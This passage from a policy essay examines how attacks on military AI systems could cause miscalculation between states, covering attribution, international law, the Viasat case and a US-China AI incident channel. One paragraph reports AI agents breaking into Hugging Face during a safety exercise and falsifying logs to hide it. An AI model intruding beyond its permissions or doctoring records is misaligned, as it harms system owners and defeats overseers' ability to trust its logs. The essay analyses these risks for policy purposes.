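RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, published on 29 September 2026, covers attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure. RAND Europe carried out the study for the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and used five scenarios to explore how such attacks could affect relations between states.

According to RAND, miscalculation and mistrust can arise because it is hard to tell an attack on an AI system from the ordinary failures of a fragile model, and hard to identify the attacker. Non-state groups make identification harder because the means to attack AI systems are becoming widely available. If a government assumes that only two rivals could corrupt its targeting software, clearing one points to the other, but clearing one suspect proves much less when dozens of groups could have done it.

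RAND also found that the perception that AI systems are vulnerable can make British defence less credible to adversaries and allies. An ally who suspects that Britain's warning data are false has less reason to act on them, even if nobody has tampered with them. In the worked example, a small suspicion was likewise enough to make a state ignore a warning that would otherwise have justified action.

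Another finding supports Acton's argument from the attacker's side. Where conventional and nuclear forces share communications, an attack on a conventional network may accidentally hit nuclear command. The attacker may not know the two are connected, and the victim may not believe it was an accident. RAND's recommendations therefore include ways for rivals to communicate during an incident.

### The case that physical effects matter more

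The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a March 2026 study by Dominika Kunertova, finds less cause for alarm in AI itself. It concludes that escalation will continue to depend on effects on the ground, such as the choice of target, physical damage and casualties, rather than on whether a weapon uses AI. The study drew on expert interviews, a workshop in Washington and scenarios.

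The workshop participants ranked possible responses to an attack in the Baltic region by a large number of AI-enabled drones. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered it politically unacceptable for NATO to repel the attack with a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics. AI's involvement did not make them willing to use nuclear weapons.

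Real events give this view some support. Spoofing has disrupted thousands of flights around the Baltic, and the affected states have responded with measurements and complaints to international bodies. The false tracks of NATO warships led to no known military response. Schneider and colleagues also cite earlier case studies, experiments and wargames that found little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. A government that sees no damage usually has time to investigate, and doubt about who is responsible gives it a reason not to retaliate.

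Waiting for physical effects is less attractive when they would be catastrophic. A leader who waits for a nuclear explosion gives up any chance to protect forces on the ground. Johnson and Krabill write that officers at NORAD have less than three minutes to assess the first signs of an attack. Acting on a false warning can also cause real damage. If a government sinks a ship because of a forged intelligence report, the other side has to respond to the sinking.

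The workshop participants knew that drones had attacked and were choosing a response. They were not deciding whether the attack was real or who had launched it, so their ranking does not contradict RAND's finding about ambiguity. The Atlantic Council study also warns that complex AI systems can make foreign interference hard to distinguish from a system failure, and predicts that AI's speed and opacity will leave more room for human error and misperception. The two studies differ mainly in emphasis. Doubtful data are unlikely to turn a minor incident into a war by themselves, but they can lead a government to believe that the incident is much more serious than it is.

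### What wargames and scenarios cannot show

Because Schneider and colleagues assigned their teams at random, they can be fairly confident that the cyber weapon caused large differences between the groups. But they cannot use the results to calculate how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons. The players risked nothing if they were wrong, and they had no live opponent who could react to an alert or apologise for a mistake. The researchers also formed the teams at random for a game of about three hours, while a real cabinet has habits, rivalries and advisers with long experience.

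A set of 115 games would also probably miss a small risk of disaster, even though that risk would matter a great deal to the countries involved. If one crisis in 1,000 led to a mistaken nuclear launch, there would be an 89 percent chance of seeing no such launch in the games.

Scenarios provide even less evidence about probability, because their writers decide what happens in them. RAND chose its five to illustrate a range of possible effects, not to estimate how common each would be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025) describes a workshop on AI in nuclear command built around four imagined worlds. One was called "Human Controlled Stability" and another "Asymmetric Instability", so the organisers had settled part of the outcome before discussion began. Such exercises can reveal a danger that planners have overlooked,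 but agreement among the participants does not show that the danger is likely.

Neither the wargame nor the West Point experiment tested the central problem, a warning of attack that sabotage may have caused. A better test would show every team the same warning, then tell some that the sensor had a history of faults, tell others that an intruder had entered its network, and tell a control group nothing more. Researchers could then compare how many teams in each group waited, went on alert, delegated authority or accused the other side. They could also tell some teams that their forces would survive an attack and others that their forces might not, to see if that affects whether teams in doubt wait or act.

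## Standards of proof and channels for use in a crisis

A government needs little evidence to disregard a doubtful sensor, but much better evidence to accuse another state or retaliate against it. Investigators often take weeks or months to collect such evidence, but leaders in a military crisis may have only minutes or hours. Several proposals would help governments investigate faster, or get through a crisis without knowing who was responsible.

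### From technical traces to a named state

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. At the technical level, specialists work out how an attack happened, including how the intruder got in, which servers were used and whether the code resembles older code. At the operational level, analysts add other intelligence and develop competing explanations. They ask what preparation the attack required, who was capable of it and whether an insider helped. At the strategic level, senior officials judge who was responsible and why, and challenge the analysts' reasoning. If the stakes are high enough, a second team may repeat the whole investigation. Political leaders then decide what to tell the public.

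Suppose investigators are 90 percent sure that the false satellite signal that misled a drone came from a particular hilltop. If the signal did come from there, they are 80 percent sure that a particular army operated the transmitter. If the army did, they are 70 percent sure that it was targeting this drone and not just protecting a nearby depot. The probability that the army deliberately targeted the drone is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent. Rid and Buchanan likewise expect uncertainty to grow as investigators move from asking how an attack worked to asking why someone ordered it.

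Other kinds of evidence can reduce this uncertainty. After intruders stole data from the Pentagon, NASA and other US agencies in the late 1990s, investigators combined the computer evidence with intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial pictures of suspect buildings, which might show newly installed equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. In 2014, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike linked a hacker's online nickname to a man whose photo album showed the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit.

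Rid and Buchanan conclude that governments can often identify attackers, and Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, agrees that states have become better at it. But most of the cases Rid and Buchanan studied were published successes, and they acknowledge that the most convincing evidence usually came from an attacker's mistake. The cases were also network intrusions, which usually leave investigators more traces than data poisoning does.

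### The attack on Viasat's satellite network

The 2022 attack on the American company Viasat shows how long attribution can take even when the evidence is good. Just after 3 a.m. UTC on 24 February, about an hour before Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine, modems in Ukraine began flooding Viasat's KA-SAT broadband network with traffic. Large numbers of modems across Europe went offline in the 45 minutes after about 4:15.

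According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), staff responded immediately and largely stabilised the network within hours, before investigators had found the cause. An intruder had entered through a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the network's management system and sent the modems commands that overwrote part of their memory. The modems carried out the commands because they were of a legitimate kind.

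Nobody fed false data to an AI system in this attack, but it is a useful test of speed. Investigators had the cooperation of the network's owner, thousands of affected modems and an obvious suspect that was invading Ukraine at the time. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case record from a cyber defence centre in Estonia, gives the main dates:

| Date in 2022 | Days after the attack | What happened |
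|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | Modems went offline |
| 25 March | 29 | The BBC reported that officials believed Russia was responsible |
| 30 March | 34 | Viasat explained how the intruder got in |
| 31 March | 35 | The security company SentinelOne published an analysis of the destructive software |
| 10 May | 75 | Britain, the United States and the EU formally blamed Russia |

The analysts may not have needed all 75 days. ITPro's *Five Eyes and US governments finally confirm Russia was behind Ukrainian government* (2022) notes that the announcement coincided with the first day of a British government cybersecurity conference. But even 29 days is about 1,400 times as long as an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight.

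ITPro also writes that SentinelOne's researchers had attributed the attack to Russia in March. CCDCOE describes a weaker finding, that the software resembled older malware that US agencies had linked to Russian military intelligence. Those agencies had attributed the older malware to two different hacking groups.

British officials told ITPro that they must be 95 to 100 percent confident before they accuse a state. The decision rule for acting on a doubtful warning justifies a 95 percent threshold if a false accusation does 19 times as much harm as failing to make a true one. An accusation can usually wait, so a high threshold does little harm, but a commander who thinks missiles are on the way could lose his forces by waiting for the same level of confidence.

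The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* blamed Russian military intelligence for an earlier attack on Ukrainian websites, but only "Russia" for the attack on Viasat. It gave no technical evidence for its conclusions. It also quoted Viasat as saying that tens of thousands of terminals could not be repaired, but according to Viasat's own report, a factory reset would fully restore them. The discrepancy does not weaken the case against Russia, but an accused government could use such a mistake to cast doubt on an accusation whose evidence is secret.

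### When a state is legally responsible

Identifying a hacker does not necessarily show that a state is legally responsible. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). A state is responsible for what its armed forces and agencies do, and for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control.

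The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has interpreted control strictly. In 1986 it held that the United States was not responsible for everything the Contra rebels did in Nicaragua, even though the United States had financed, trained and equipped them. A government that pays a hacking group may therefore not be responsible for every false reading the group creates. The government may still have a separate duty to stop harmful activity on its territory, which is why ICAO could find against Russia without identifying a military unit.

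In 2015 a UN group of government experts concluded that tracing a cyber operation to a state's territory or computers may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that governments should substantiate their accusations. Another group repeated this in 2021. These recommendations are not binding and do not specify how much evidence an accuser needs or who should see it. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that states have no legal obligation to publish their evidence.

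### Responding to the wrong state

An injured state can respond with *countermeasures*, acts short of force that would normally break its obligations to the other state, such as disabling a server there. Under Article 49 of the UN articles, they are lawful only against a state responsible for a wrongful act, and only to make it comply with its obligations. Their effects should be reversible as far as possible. Chatham House, a London research institute, writes that Article 49's basic rule is generally considered to reflect customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

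The International Law Commission (2001) says in its commentary that a state acting on its own assessment does so at its own risk, so a state that responds to the wrong country has no legal justification, however careful it was. Suppose State A imitates State B's methods so well that State C blames B and disables its servers. C has broken its obligations to B, even though all the evidence pointed to B. The rule protects B, which did nothing wrong, and gives C a reason to check for forgeries before it acts. The United States has instead emphasised reasonableness. In 2016 Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that states cannot be absolutely certain about attribution and must act reasonably on the information they have.

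Lawyers disagree more sharply about mistaken self-defence. On the strict view, the UN Charter allows self-defence only if an armed attack occurs, so a false alarm cannot justify force, however honest the mistake. The ICJ came close to this view in a 2003 case about US attacks on Iranian oil platforms. It required the United States to prove that Iran had carried out the attacks that prompted the US response, and found the evidence that Iran had laid a mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

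Other lawyers argue that a state should be judged only by what it could reasonably have known at the time, because leaders must often decide before they can establish the facts. But if a mistaken attack were lawful, the innocent country would arguably have no right to defend itself. One compromise is to treat the attack as unlawful but excusable, and require compensation. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the US government said the crew had believed they were defending their ship. In 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability, so the settlement did not resolve the legal question.

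If reasonableness does count, a government that had ignored a known weakness in its AI software, or struck without checking an available second sensor, would find it harder to defend its mistake.

### Deceiving a military system in war and peace

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions permits armies at war to deceive each other with ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation. A printed pattern that makes a drone's software overlook a launcher is therefore lawful in principle, and so is a false radar track. Deception becomes *perfidy*, which is illegal, if soldiers pretend to have legal protection in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy. For example, it would be perfidy to make a launcher appear as an ambulance on the enemy's screens and then kill troops who held their fire for that reason.

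The law is less settled when false data lead an enemy to strike civilians. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), two Dutch officers explain that an operation counts as an "attack" under the law of war if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. An intruder who moves a target's coordinates from an arms depot to a school can expect deaths at the school, so he has arguably attacked it himself. If he only deletes a truck from a map, that is probably not an attack. Lawyers disagree about which rules apply in that case, and about whether data count as an object.

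Covert poisoning of the kind Conti proposes is harder to classify, because the saboteur cannot know what the model will later misread. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that someone who intends only to fool a targeting system may also cause economic losses or civilian harm.

The permission to use ruses does not apply in peacetime. Under the ICJ's 1986 judgment, an intervention is unlawful only if it coerces a state in matters that the state may decide for itself, such as its defence policy. A government that sees a false warship track is misinformed but can still choose its response, so it is hard to call the track coercive. Blinding a country's air defences until its government accepts a demand would be a much clearer case of coercion. France holds that a cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty without coercing it, while Britain denies that such a separate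 rule exists.

On a widely held view, a cyber operation is a use of force if its effects are comparable to those of conventional weapons. Steering an airliner into a mountain with false navigation signals would probably qualify. Causing a false alarm that officers correct within minutes probably would not, but they might order a real strike before they correct it.

### What could help within minutes

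Only measures prepared in advance can help in the first minutes of a crisis. RAND recommends fallback options for military systems that use AI. Such options can work before anyone knows why the data are false. In June 1980, for example, US officers could rely on the direct sensor feeds long before engineers found the suspected chip.

The main difficulty with a manual fallback is staffing. Software such as the Maven Smart System lets a small team do the work of a much larger one, so armed forces would not have enough people to do all of that work by hand. They could keep and practise a manual fallback for the few warnings that might lead to a strike or a nuclear alert, but it would not help if it depended on the same spoofed receiver as the software.

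Rivals would have to agree on limits before a crisis. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no end date, but China is not a party, and the promise to notify does not forbid interference. Further promises could be *confidence-building measures*, steps meant to reduce mistrust between rivals. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) considers such measures for AI in nuclear command.

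A ban on interfering with nuclear warning systems would help if both sides kept it, because officers could then assume that most failures were accidental. But neither side could verify that the other had stayed out of its networks. Armed forces would also be reluctant to spare warning satellites that also support an enemy's conventional defences. And if a government found an intruder despite the ban, it might take the intrusion as a sign of war.

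RAND also recommends that allies share information about incidents and that governments conduct after-action reviews. A review comes too late for the crisis that prompted it, but it can help in the next one by showing how often a particular kind of anomaly turns out to be sabotage. That estimate will be too low if investigators mistook skilful attacks for faults. Allies who share live readings can get an answer much sooner. If receivers in Poland and Lithuania lose their positions at the same moment, a broken receiver is an unlikely explanation.

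### The channel between the United States and China

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

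In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that work on the dialogue had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he said the two countries were still establishing the channel, which they would use to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described it as under development. Neither government appears to have announced that the channel works or that anyone has used it.

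Each country has to do much of the preparation at home. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on when to notify each other, and probably need technical staff for the job. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

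The channel could be most useful for accidents that look like attacks. VOA reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If such agents entered a Chinese power company's network, investigators might trace them to American computers and conclude that Washington had sent them. A quick warning with details the company could check would give China a reason to consider that the intrusion was an accident.

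The channel may not cover many of the other causes of false data. EconoTimes describes it as a channel for serious incidents involving each country's own advanced models, which would leave out an ordinary sensor fault. A government is also unlikely to report its own covert sabotage.

Even a truthful message has to reach the people watching the screens. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice on to the radar crew.

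### Proof, secrecy and denial

Suppose State C uses such a channel to ask State B whether it interfered with C's radar, and B says no. The denial is weak evidence of innocence because a guilty government would almost certainly deny it too. If an innocent B would always deny interfering and a guilty B would do so 95 percent of the time, the denial lowers the probability that B interfered only from 50 percent to about 49 percent. Russia's repeated denials that it carries out offensive cyber operations were similarly weak evidence in the Viasat case.

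B can be more convincing by offering evidence that C can check and that a guilty state would be reluctant to give, such as its network logs. If an innocent B would hand them over 60 percent of the time and a guilty B 10 percent of the time, the offer lowers the same suspicion to about 14 percent. But an innocent B may refuse because C could use the logs to find ways to attack its network.

C has a similar problem if it wants to prove its accusation. It may have to reveal a secret receiver, an intercepted call or an informant, and B could then avoid the receiver, change its codes or arrest the informant. C may also want to keep its method of detection secret, as Bergman did with the false ship tracks.

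Rid and Buchanan accept that publication can harm sources but think governments overlook its benefits. Details make an accusation more credible, let outsiders improve the analysis and help other potential victims defend themselves. Publicity can also interrupt an operation. After the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese military hacking unit in 2013, the unit's activity stopped for 41 days and remained below normal for months.

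Governments can sometimes publish part of their evidence. When the United States indicted five Chinese officers in 2014, it described the victims and the stolen files in detail but revealed little of the evidence linking the officers to the thefts. The Baltic states could be more open about navigation interference, since anyone with suitable equipment can measure it. A government whose best evidence is secret can show it to allies and make a joint accusation, as Britain, the United States and the EU did over Viasat. The allies' agreement is less persuasive if they all relied on the same intelligence. In a crisis, the accuser may also need to convince the rival government, from which it most wants to hide its sources.
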